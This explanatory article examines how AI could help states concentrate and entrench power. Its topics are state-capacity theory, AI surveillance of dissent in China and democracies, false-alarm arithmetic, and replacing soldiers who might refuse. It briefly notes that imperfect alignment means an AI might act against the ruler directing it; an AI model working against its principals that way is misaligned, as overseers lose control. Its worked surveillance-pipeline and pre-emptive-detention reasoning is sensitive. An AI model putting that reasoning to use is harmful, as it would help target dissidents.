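# AI and the concentration of power in states

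## What limits a state's power, and how AI could change it

Artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power by letting a state, or the few people who run it, gain control that nobody else can check. The argument for taking this possibility seriously begins with the fact that every ruler so far has needed other people to watch the population, fight wars, run offices, pay taxes and report what was going on. Any of them could refuse, stall, desert or lie. If AI systems do enough of that work, a government no longer needs to bargain with people for it.

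The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote during the Vietnam War that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She allowed that robot soldiers might be an exception. Discussing this passage in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz points out that people must still build, program and maintain the machines. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves far more easily than someone ordered to kill dissenters.

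States depend on their citizens for more than force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) follows the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that states became more responsive to citizens largely because they needed their labour, taxes and military service. On this view, the need for willing participants may matter more than elections, though elections are more visible. Large projects can require many such participants. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Whoever runs a workforce that large has to persuade its members that the work is at least acceptable.

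This is only a tendency. The Soviet Union needed millions of workers, soldiers and officials, but repressed them anyway. A state's dependence on people gives them leverage only if they can withhold their cooperation together, so the argument about AI has to cover their ability to organise as well as their usefulness to the state.

Some AI developers want AI systems themselves to be able to refuse orders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the company Anthropic trains its Claude models to hold. In a passage that *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes, it compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

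### Authority, capacity and entrenchment

Sovereign authority is the recognised right to make binding decisions over a territory and enforce them, by force if necessary. State capacity is the ability to carry out what the state decides to do, such as collecting taxes, counting the population, policing and providing supplies. Lebanon has sovereign authority but rather little state capacity after a civil war and the economic collapse that began in 2019. The United Kingdom has both, but its voters can still dismiss the government.

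Power concentration is a shift of decisive political, military or economic control to fewer people, as happened in Chile in 1973, when a military coup replaced an elected government. Power is entrenched when ordinary means such as elections, courts or protest can no longer remove those who hold it, as was the case in Chile for most of the next seventeen years. Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that a regime or its aims would very probably persist for a very long time. Chile's regime never reached lock-in, since it lost a plebiscite in 1988 and handed over the presidency in 1990.

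Published definitions of extreme power concentration differ on whether it has to last. 80,000 Hours defines it as a situation in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. It expects such a situation to be hard to reverse, but does not require it to be permanent. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that this actor or group use the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the result become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

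The stricter definition is more useful here because it shows how much an argument has to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that concentration alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction fail. For example, evidence that a police force has bought better cameras is relevant to the acquisition of power but does not settle the other two conditions.

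### Two kinds of state power

A state can become more powerful in two ways, which the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in civil society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out political decisions across the whole territory. A Roman or Chinese emperor could order almost any subject's execution, "provided the person is at hand". A modern democracy can't do that, yet it taxes nearly everyone's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

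The two vary independently, and Mann derives four ideal types from them:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, ancient Egypt | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Infrastructural power has grown over the long run as techniques such as writing, coinage and fast communication improved, while despotic power has gone up and down with no trend.

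Like writing and coinage, AI directly raises a state's infrastructural power: it lets the state read more files, watch more streets and answer more letters. This does not give a president the right to ignore a parliament. The route to despotic power is indirect, and Mann's own examples suggest how it might work. He thinks that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did, where the state had little despotic power and people took part. If reach depends on participation, despotism reduces it, but a state whose reach came from machines might avoid that loss. This is an inference from Mann, who was writing long before anyone could test it.

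The best reason for doubt also comes from Mann, who argues that hardly any technique of power belongs permanently to the state. Scribes in Mesopotamian temple-storehouses developed writing to keep accounts, and early empires relied on it. Once simpler alphabets appeared, traders and village priests took up writing too, and it began to undermine the despotisms it had served. States also borrow techniques from others, as when the Soviet Union adopted accounting and surveillance methods that capitalist firms had pioneered. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* finds a similar ambiguity in the United States, where infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but also gives firms and civil society groups ways to contest what the state does. Whether AI spreads as the alphabet did depends a good deal on who can afford to run it.

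### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson plot the power of the state against the power of society to organise and hold the state to account. They argue that liberty survives in a corridor between the two axes, where state and society are both strong enough to check each other. Staying there takes continual effort, because society has to get better at controlling the state as the state takes on more tasks. They call this race the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place.

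One way out is for the state to dominate society, as in China, the example Robinson gives in an interview with Prospect. The other is for the state to be too weak to govern, as in Yemen or Lebanon. A weak state does not make people free either, because where no state keeps order, society often does so through restrictive customs, which the book calls a "cage of norms". According to MIT News, the book argues that a state can break this cage as long as social groups curb the state in turn.

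*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) later turned this picture into a formal model, in which an elite that builds state capacity competes with a society that builds its capacity for collective action. Both kinds of capacity are productive, but each side also uses its own to compete for control of policy. Each kind becomes easier to extend once it has passed a threshold, so small early differences grow. If the elite starts well ahead, the result is a despotic state, as in Prussia. If society starts well ahead, the result is a weak state, as in Montenegro. If they start about level, the result is an "inclusive" state, as in Switzerland.

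Two of its results bear on AI. The first is that the inclusive state ends up with the most capacity, because an elite that already dominates society has less reason to keep investing. This implies that despotisms fall behind, but it depends on capacity being expensive to build, and cheap AI could make that less true. The second is that the same boost to the state can lift a weak state into the corridor but push a balanced one out of it, toward despotism. A tool that helps Somalia collect taxes might therefore do real harm in a country where the courts and the press can barely check the state.

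AI could also weaken states. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI takes its authority from neither law nor the state and may bypass both. It also argues that a state changes its own nature when it lets firms such as Palantir into its health, tax and defence departments. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) reports that many governments, particularly in the Global South, have formal authority over digital systems but lack the technical means to exercise it. Both problems would reduce a state's power relative to companies, and this could happen even while its police grew stronger.

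Nobody had plotted the corridor with numbers until *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) did so for twelve countries, using language models to score them. For each decade, a model first listed the events and trends that affected state or society. In a second prompt, it received that list, the scores for all earlier decades and a fixed rubric, and it scored the state and society from 0 to 10. On the state axis, 0 to 2 means collapse and 9 to 10 means near-total penetration of society. The society axis runs from atomised individuals to a public that pervasively checks the state. For Britain in 1829–1838, the developments considered included the founding of the Metropolitan Police and the Great Reform Act, and the model raised the state's score from 7.5 to 8.0 and society's from 6.5 to 7.5.

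These are some of the positions at the end of the series, in 2020, as Claude Opus 4.8 scored them:

| Country | Society | State | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 8.0 | 8.5 | In the corridor, both strong |
| Zambia | 5.8 | 6.0 | In the corridor |
| Colombia | 6.4 | 5.7 | Lower part of the corridor |
| DR Congo | 3.2 | 3.2 | Weak on both |
| Lebanon | 4.8 | 1.9 | Below it, state barely present |

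China and Iran are above the corridor. In Iran, the four models' average score for the state rises above 8 in the 1980s, while their average score for society falls sharply after the popular revolution.

The scores are best read as a rough summary of accepted opinion. Songhori compared them with V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings. Changes in the society scores matched changes in the experts' ratings to some extent (a rank correlation of 0.66 for China and 0.40 for France, where 1 is perfect agreement). For most countries, changes in the state scores hardly matched, partly because the V-Dem measure he chose covers only control of territory. The models were probably trained on V-Dem, so any agreement with it may not be independent evidence. They were also trained on the book. In the British example, the model's output mentioned how Acemoglu and Robinson classify the period before it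 gave any score. The four models' scores for how India's state power had changed also agreed poorly (0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance), so the 8.5 in the table deserves little weight.

### The fusion of AI with sovereign authority

Much of the worry in this field concerns the fusion of AI with sovereign authority, in which a state's binding decisions or means of force run through AI systems that the state or its head controls. This fusion takes three forms. AI can carry out officials' decisions, as when software assesses a tax bill or a drone flies to a target that an officer chose. AI can also make the decision itself, such as who gets a benefit or what the drone should hit. Or the state can control the organisations that build AI, through ownership, contracts or legal orders. The first form removes the clerk or soldier who might have refused, the second removes the official or adviser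 who might have done so, and the third removes a company's ability to withhold its product.

"Sovereign AI" sounds similar but usually means something else. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) defines it as national control over data, computing infrastructure, models and the norms built into them, and treats it as a matter of degree. A country could train its own language model for schools without any fusion. The United Arab Emirates is pursuing both. It has a state-led programme for national AI and, as Singh and Sengupta report, aims to have the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, for which it has partnered with Microsoft.

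How far fusion could go depends on what AI systems can do. As of December 2026, the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, can plan and act through software over many steps, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, which also have stronger models they have not released. Robots are less dependable than software. Methods for making AI systems follow their developers' intentions, and for monitoring whether they do, are still imperfect. 80,000 Hours notes that this might deter a would-be autocrat, who has to worry that the AI will act against him. A few companies dominate the hardware. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent by value in early 2026, and report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's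 AI computing capacity. With the strongest models and the hardware this concentrated, the spread of the alphabet is, for now, a poor guide to how the strongest AI will spread.

### Protection from private power

More capacity does not by itself make a state more dangerous. Mann lists keeping internal order among the most persistent things that states do. He observes that it may protect the majority from arbitrary seizures by the socially and economically powerful, although he thinks it mainly protects property from people who have none. Capacity gained from AI can also be used in different ways. If AI improves a tax office's records, they can help it find a billionaire's hidden income or a dissident's donors. A state that cannot find the hidden income leaves its citizens exposed to anyone rich enough to ignore the state.

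This makes remedies hard to design. 80,000 Hours concedes that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Weakening the state across the board would have the reverse problem, and a country would then leave the corridor because its state was too weak rather than too strong.

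## Surveillance and the repression of dissent

Rulers have always needed other people to watch the population, but AI already does much of this work. It used to take an enormous workforce. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more unofficial informants in a country of 16 million. To repress dissent, the police must also combine the information they collect, identify the people it concerns, decide who looks dangerous, investigate those people and punish them. A shortage of staff at any step protects people from the steps that follow.

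### From collection to punishment

States once collected information by using informants, following people and steaming open letters. Phones, cameras and internet providers now gather most of it as a by-product, and for years this gave states more than they could use. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) recalls that after Edward Snowden revealed how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting, the agency struggled to show Congress any results and could point only to a single $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. London, similarly, has cameras everywhere and almost nobody watching what they record. AI helps states use this information mainly by turning speech, pictures and foreign languages into searchable text.

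Joining databases used to require a clerk to find the same person in the tax file, the hotel register and the police index, often under different spellings. In China, a project called Xueliang aims to merge separate camera networks. Annahar's *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* describes a police dashboard in Zhangjiakou that shows which carriage and seat a person occupied on the train from Beijing, and adds photographs from the ticket gates at local ski resorts. Much of this is ordinary database engineering. Getting one agency to hand its records to another is often harder, and AI does not solve that problem.

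Detectives used to identify a face in a crowd by showing a photograph to witnesses. Software now compares the face with a stored collection of faces. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract in which a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people. Online, identifying someone mostly means joining records. Ball points out that using an anonymous X account just once to log in to a delivery service may tie it to a real name and a home address.

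An officer could judge only the few people he had heard of, whereas software can score everyone for suspicion. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the country's internet filter. The company's researchers wanted language models to combine location histories, social ties and browsing into profiles of "harmful" individuals, and to predict what they would do next and with whom. The leak is better evidence of the company's aims than of its results, because nobody outside knows how accurate the predictions are. By 2024 the researchers were short of chips and had turned back towards older methods.

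Other Chinese projects try to predict events. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a Fujian Police Academy patent for a system that uses data from sound sensors, camera feeds and official reports to alert the police when a "potential mass incident" starts to develop. The patented system may never be built, but local governments across the country are installing AI tracking and prediction systems, Olcott found in *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (2026), which drew on more than a dozen procurement documents.

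Language models probably make the most difference to investigation. Reading one suspect's messages and tracing his contacts could take an officer weeks, so the police did it for few people. A model can make a first pass for every suspect. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) notes that state surveillance systems already use abilities that any widely available model now has, such as classifying text, mapping social networks and picking out names. Russia's Oculus project, for example, automatically detects forbidden text and monitors the people who share it. In Chinese cities, officers in command centres have been directing patrols with data filtered by AI. According to *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), language models are now taking over that job as well.

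Punishment is the least automated step, and people still have to make arrests. But Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) reports that China's 206 System analyses evidence and recommends sentences, and that prisons use AI to monitor inmates' facial expressions.

Digital surveillance has replaced some of the Chinese state's human watchers and made the rest more obedient. A researcher writing for the Social Science Research Council saw human agents still at work all over Shaanxi province in 2023, alongside the digital systems. Chinese cities employ "grid workers", who keep an eye on households and mediate conflicts. Their phones now report their location to the state, and they have to upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. The sociologist Han Zhang and his team studied 51,611 procurement contracts and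 found that protests fell in cities that monitored grid workers in this way. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) presents this monitoring as an answer to an old problem for dictators, whose agents shirk and file false reports.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, 5,000 are protest organisers. The police have a detector that correctly flags 99 per cent of organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 4,950 organisers, but also about 500,000 other people, because non-organisers are so much more numerous. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged is an organiser.

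This makes a lawful investigation unworkable. A judge who needs specific grounds to authorise a search cannot accept odds of one in a hundred. The list is also too long, because spending one working day on each name would occupy about 2,300 officers for a year.

An autocrat may not mind if a list of suspects contains many false alarms, because his police can question, dismiss or detain people on it without proving anything, and those people cannot sue. Benson and Goldstein argue that even poor predictions make a state more repressive, because they make people afraid in their ordinary lives. But if false alarms lead the police to punish people more or less at random, obedience no longer keeps anyone safe, and people have less reason to obey. Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance helps autocrats identify whom to repress, so that they can replace expensive benefits for everybody with targeted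 repression of a few. A list on which 99 names in 100 are wrong does little to help them do this.

Cheap follow-up by AI could make this flagging useful to the state. Suppose that a second system reads everything the state holds on each flagged person, keeps 95 per cent of the organisers on the list and clears 98 per cent of the others.

| | Organisers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 5,000 | 49,995,000 |
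| On the list after the first detector | 4,950 | about 500,000 |
| On the list after AI follow-up | about 4,700 | about 10,000 |

About one in three people on the list is now correctly flagged, and fewer than 70 officers could work through it in a year. At a dollar per person, the review would cost about half a million dollars. Police in a democracy might even persuade a judge with a one-in-three chance of being right, but the state would already have read the files of half a million innocent people.

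The weak point is the assumption that the second system makes different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same phone records and one misclassifies a journalist as an organiser, the other probably will too. Any real detector is also unlikely to reach 99 per cent on a category as vague as "organiser".

### Stopping a protest early

A regime may be able to prevent mass protest by finding a few thousand organisers, even if millions of other people remain discontented. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed why, using the example of 100 people in a square who will each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start alone, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100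 are rioting.

In an invented variation, the police detain the person with threshold 1 the night before. The first person still breaks a window, but the next person needs to see two rioters and sees only one. The riot ends there, and 98 people who would have joined go home.

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the crowd stops growing once F(r) = r. An arrest leaves a gap in the sequence of thresholds, and the size of the riot depends on where the gap falls. If the police detain the person with threshold 50 instead, 50 people still riot.

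The example makes repression look easier than it is, because it has exactly one person at each threshold. With two people at threshold 1, detaining one of them would not stop the cascade. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), who revisit the model, stress that small differences in who is in a crowd can also set off a cascade. Nor can anyone observe people's thresholds. Kuran (1989) points out that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1978–79, and that the revolution surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led it from exile. People who hide their opinions from the police also hide them from one another, so a regime can look secure until shortly before it falls, as Bangladesh's did in 2024.

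To prevent a protest, the police can detain many likely organisers in advance and hope to include the ones who matter. Or they can make protest riskier for everybody, which raises the number of companions each person needs before joining. If each of the 100 people needed just one more companion than before, nobody would start.

### Face recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance helps states repress dissent comes from China, and the main study predates the spread of language models. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, compares 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in Chinese prefectures between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between face-recognition firms and police or other security agencies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by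 about 0.2 standard deviations. To test whether the unrest caused the purchases, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest predicted by local weather combined with unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced protest, since the places that buy the most are the places where people protest, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather again. Conditions that usually go with unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. The same increase in face recognition and cameras together cut it by half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference either, which makes it less likely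 that the result merely reflects well-run local governments. Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The technology was not randomly assigned, and in two of the four versions of the test, the one-quarter reduction is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards. Beraja and colleagues do not think that AI is the main source of China's stability.

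*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, covers far more protests (136,330). It also maps China's cameras by running image recognition on 8.2 million street-view pictures. Cameras suppress protest in the most heavily watched spots, but only within about 200 metres, and some protests seem to move a block or two away. Cities whose police have bought face recognition have fewer protests, especially if they also have many cameras, but having more cameras is not by itself reliably linked to fewer protests. The paper's explanation is that face recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows, while cameras only make people careful about where they stand. That fits the earlier finding about cameras, although the city-level result is a correlation.

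Fear of surveillance also seems to wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) compared national surveys taken around two Chinese pilot projects. New surveillance made people markedly more compliant at first, but the effect faded as they got used to it, and adding more surveillance did not restore it. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (2025), by the same researchers, used survey experiments with over 2,000 people and found less support for surveillance among those who were aware of its repressive aims. If deterrence fades, a regime has to rely more on finding dissidents in time to stop them, which AI helps it do.

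### Six systems in six countries

China is an extreme case, which leaves open how much of this depends on dictatorship. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems, three of them in countries that are not at war and that Freedom House, which rates political rights, calls free.

| System | Purpose | Some of what Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Private number-plate cameras in over 6,000 cities | Police often give vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little |
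| Facial recognition vans, Britain | 13 police forces use them to find suspects | Officers have wide discretion and no specific law binds them |
| SlimmeCheck, Netherlands | Amsterdam's test of software to spot welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender, Israel | Picks out suspected militants in Gaza | About 10 per cent of identifications were wrong |
| IJOP, China | Pools police, medical, phone and other records in Xinjiang | Simple rules decide whom to detain |
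| Sfera, Russia | Payment by face on the Moscow metro | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

The researchers followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. Their sources included journalism, audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and testimony, most of which they examined in July and August 2025. At each stage they looked for features that help a government to coerce people, escape accountability, maintain safeguards for show, control information, repress people in advance or exclude a minority.

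The researchers had expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. Several appeared in both: pooled data, civilian systems turned to police use, gaps in the law, overreliance on automation, staff who ignored safeguards, and harm to minorities. Sfera was introduced as a convenience for passengers, but Muscovites who had protested before later reported that police arrested them ahead of big holidays, when no protest had yet been planned. Israel's army says that analysts check Lavender's targets against international law. Investigative reports say that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was male.

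The technology was often crude. In Xinjiang, advanced image recognition feeds a set of simple rules, and the result is mass detention. The base-rate example suggests that this can happen because a state that accepts false alarms does not need much accuracy. A surveillance system also does not have to be centralised. Flock's cameras belong to many separate businesses, neighbourhood associations and police departments, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for misuse or to shut down the whole system.

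Six cases cannot show how common such systems are. Sania and colleagues chose them partly because enough information existed in English, though details of design and testing were still missing for most. The cases also differ greatly, from SlimmeCheck, a welfare test in Amsterdam, to Lavender, a wartime targeting system. More importantly, the study looked for features that enable repression and left features that restrain it for later work. It therefore shows that democracies build systems with dangerous features, but not that these do as much harm there as in Xinjiang. Amsterdam scrapped SlimmeCheck after bias audits, the only confirmed closure among the six. Lavender may also be out of use. The other four are expanding, two of them in democracies.

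### Exports

Surveillance AI is also traded internationally. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215, but about 85 per cent of the deals came from countries other than China. Schneier (2025), in *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, quotes a more recent summary that also ranks China first.

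Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American exports do not follow this pattern. These purchases also coincide with a decline in the buyers' democratic institutions, but they may not have caused it, since a government that is dismantling its courts might well buy cameras at the same time. The data cover the number of deals, not their value or how the technology is used, and come largely from company announcements, which may understate American sales to unpopular regimes. Excluding American exports from the comparison barely changed the results.

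According to Benson and Goldstein, Geedge has exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that China's system is formidable because it combines technology with the Communist Party's organisation, and that imported hardware will improve another regime's surveillance without matching China's. A government cannot, for example, import the grid workers along with the hardware.

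### Federal agencies in the United States

American federal agencies have been combining more of their data since 2025. That March, President Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos" that told agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records, with the stated aim of finding waste and fraud. The same month, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Such a review is much closer than the data sharing order to ranking people by their political speech. In September 2025, a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech.

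Federal agents can also use data that others collect. Sania and colleagues describe informal sharing arrangements that let agents bypass state laws on number-plate records.

Ball imagines how such pieces might be combined. In his scenario, federal agents identify protesters from legally bought data, AI personas infiltrate the protesters' group chats, and facial recognition is ready for mass arrests before any street protest begins. The scenario is hypothetical, but Ball argues that the technology for every part of it already exists and that an administration could at least claim in court that current law allows it.

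### What could block it

End-to-end encryption blocks the first step, because someone who taps the network cannot read the messages. But it doesn't stop a phone company from knowing roughly where a phone is, and the Geedge researchers were working largely with locations, contacts and browsing records. It also doesn't protect against a member of the group who passes messages on. Placing an informant in a group chat used to take a person and a lot of time. Benson and Goldstein report that another Chinese company, GoLaxy, builds profiles of people from social media and uses adaptable AI personas to engage and manipulate them. Ball's scenario of infiltrated chats is therefore close to what a company already offers, although there is no public count of how often it works.

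Limits on combining data have a poor record. State laws on number-plate data have not stopped informal sharing. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data restricts how organisations store and transfer such data, but exempts the police and the security services. A rule gives dissidents little protection if one executive order can relax it, or if it exempts the agencies most likely to abuse the data. Sania and colleagues recommend strict rules on sharing between agencies and fixed limits on how long they may keep data. Deleting records by a fixed deadline also prevents later governments from searching them.

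Warrants are a stronger safeguard if they apply early enough. A rule that police need specific grounds before they open anyone's file would rule out the AI follow-up in the invented example, because a one-in-a-hundred chance is not specific grounds. But if police need a warrant only for the arrest, the follow-up can supply the grounds. American law has a large gap here. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the ruling applied to location data bought from commercial brokers. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

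Testing has produced the clearest success. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck before adopting it, let outsiders evaluate it and published the results, so officials had figures showing that it did worse than the existing process. Sania and colleagues suggest that governments should decide what results a system must achieve before any pilot begins. This approach works where the people in charge count a false accusation as a failure.

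## Replacing soldiers and police who might refuse orders

Better surveillance helps a government identify whom to arrest, but somebody still has to make the arrest. A ruler can punish a disobedient soldier only if other soldiers will carry out the punishment. If enough soldiers refuse at once, nobody is left to punish them. Soldiers therefore watch what others do before deciding whether to obey, much like the rioters in Granovetter's model, and an army that has obeyed for decades can stop obeying within days.

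### Refusals in Leipzig, Beijing and Manila

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's government, which had called up thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some of the militiamen stayed at home. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the local party, rang Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer and let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The local leaders in Leipzig had not wanted to take sole responsibility for ordering a massacre, even though no unit had changed sides.

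In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused an order to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing to enforce martial law. According to the court transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he objected that good and bad people were mixed together in the crowds, and suggested keeping the army in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said that his superiors had appointed him and could also dismiss him. But he passed the order on by telephone, and he told the court that his unit should have carried it out even though he would not take part. The army went in without him and fired on civilians on 3–4 June.

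Xu refused alone and others took his place, but in the Philippines in February 1986, refusal spread. The defence minister and the deputy chief of staff broke with President Ferdinand Marcos, and crowds gathered to protect them. Marines with orders to attack refused to drive their vehicles through the people in the road. Marcos fled on the fourth day of the revolt.

### How much defection matters

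*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. The researchers counted a defection only where the security forces' obedience broke down on a large scale. In campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, such defections multiplied the odds of success by more than four. Among nonviolent campaigns alone, they multiplied the odds by about 46, which would raise a 20 per cent chance of success to 92 per cent.

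The evidence does not show that defection decides whether uprisings succeed. The estimate of 46 comes from only 94 campaigns, and nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections. The data also do not record the order of events, so some soldiers may have abandoned a regime because it was already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their study design cannot establish causality. They found no clear effect of defection in violent campaigns.

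Why soldiers defect is also uncertain. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) calls the evidence that peaceful protest encourages defection "limited and mixed", partly because earlier studies combined different kinds of disloyalty. Neu (2018) argues that defection becomes more likely as crowds grow. Personal ties to protesters may also matter. The activist publication Waging Nonviolence (2026) suggests that this may be partly why so many of the US immigration agents in Minneapolis came from distant states. If a government benefits from sending agents without local ties, it might benefit more from sending machines, which have no personal ties.

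Soldiers who can refuse a ruler's orders can also overthrow him. In Egypt, the army let President Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 and then overthrew his elected successor in 2013. Ashley studied nonviolent revolutions from 1945 to 2013 and found that coups and civil wars were more likely afterwards if the security forces had defected. Obedient machines would protect elected governments as well as dictators from their generals, so the danger depends on whose orders the machines obey.

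### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory describes what rulers have to give in return for support. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a dictatorship, few ordinary soldiers belong to the winning coalition, but their commanders often do.

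The leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and monopolies, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Private goods are the cheaper way to please a small coalition. In Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a speaker explains that the leader has to pay supporters just enough that they would not do better by defecting to a rival. A large selectorate, the pool from which supporters are drawn, lowers this amount. According to *Policy failure and political survival*, supporters who have many possible replacements fear exclusion from future coalitions, so leaders can survive with less effort.

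In a hypothetical country with yearly revenue of $2 billion and a selectorate of 100,000, the ruler needs 1,000 commanders and officials until automation cuts that number to 10.

Suppose each supporter values public spending of G dollars at k ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is $1 million, so that each doubling of public spending brings him the same benefit. One more dollar of public spending is then worth k/G to each supporter and Wk/G to a coalition of W supporters, while one more dollar in bribes is worth one dollar to the coalition. The ruler buys support most cheaply when these two values are equal, at G = kW. Public spending is therefore $1 billion with 1,000 supporters and $10 million with 10.

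The bribes depend on what a rival could offer. At best, he could match the public spending and share out the rest of his first year's revenue, which gives each supporter y = (R − G)/W. After that he would choose his coalition afresh, and a defector would have only a W/S chance of a place in it. The ruler must pay each supporter a yearly sum z that makes staying just as attractive:

z/(1 − δ) = y + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (W/S) × z

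Here δ is the value today of a dollar next year, which the example sets at 0.9.

| | W = 1,000 | W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's best first-year offer to each supporter | $1 million | $199 million |
| Ruler's yearly payment to each supporter | $101,000 | $19.9 million |
| All payments to supporters | $101 million | $199 million |
| Public spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Left for the ruler | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion |

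Each supporter's loyalty costs almost 200 times as much as before, because a rival could divide the treasury among so few people. The total cost of staying in power still falls from $1.1 billion to $209 million, and the public bears the whole loss. The exact figures come from invented values, but the theory predicts the shift from public to private spending.

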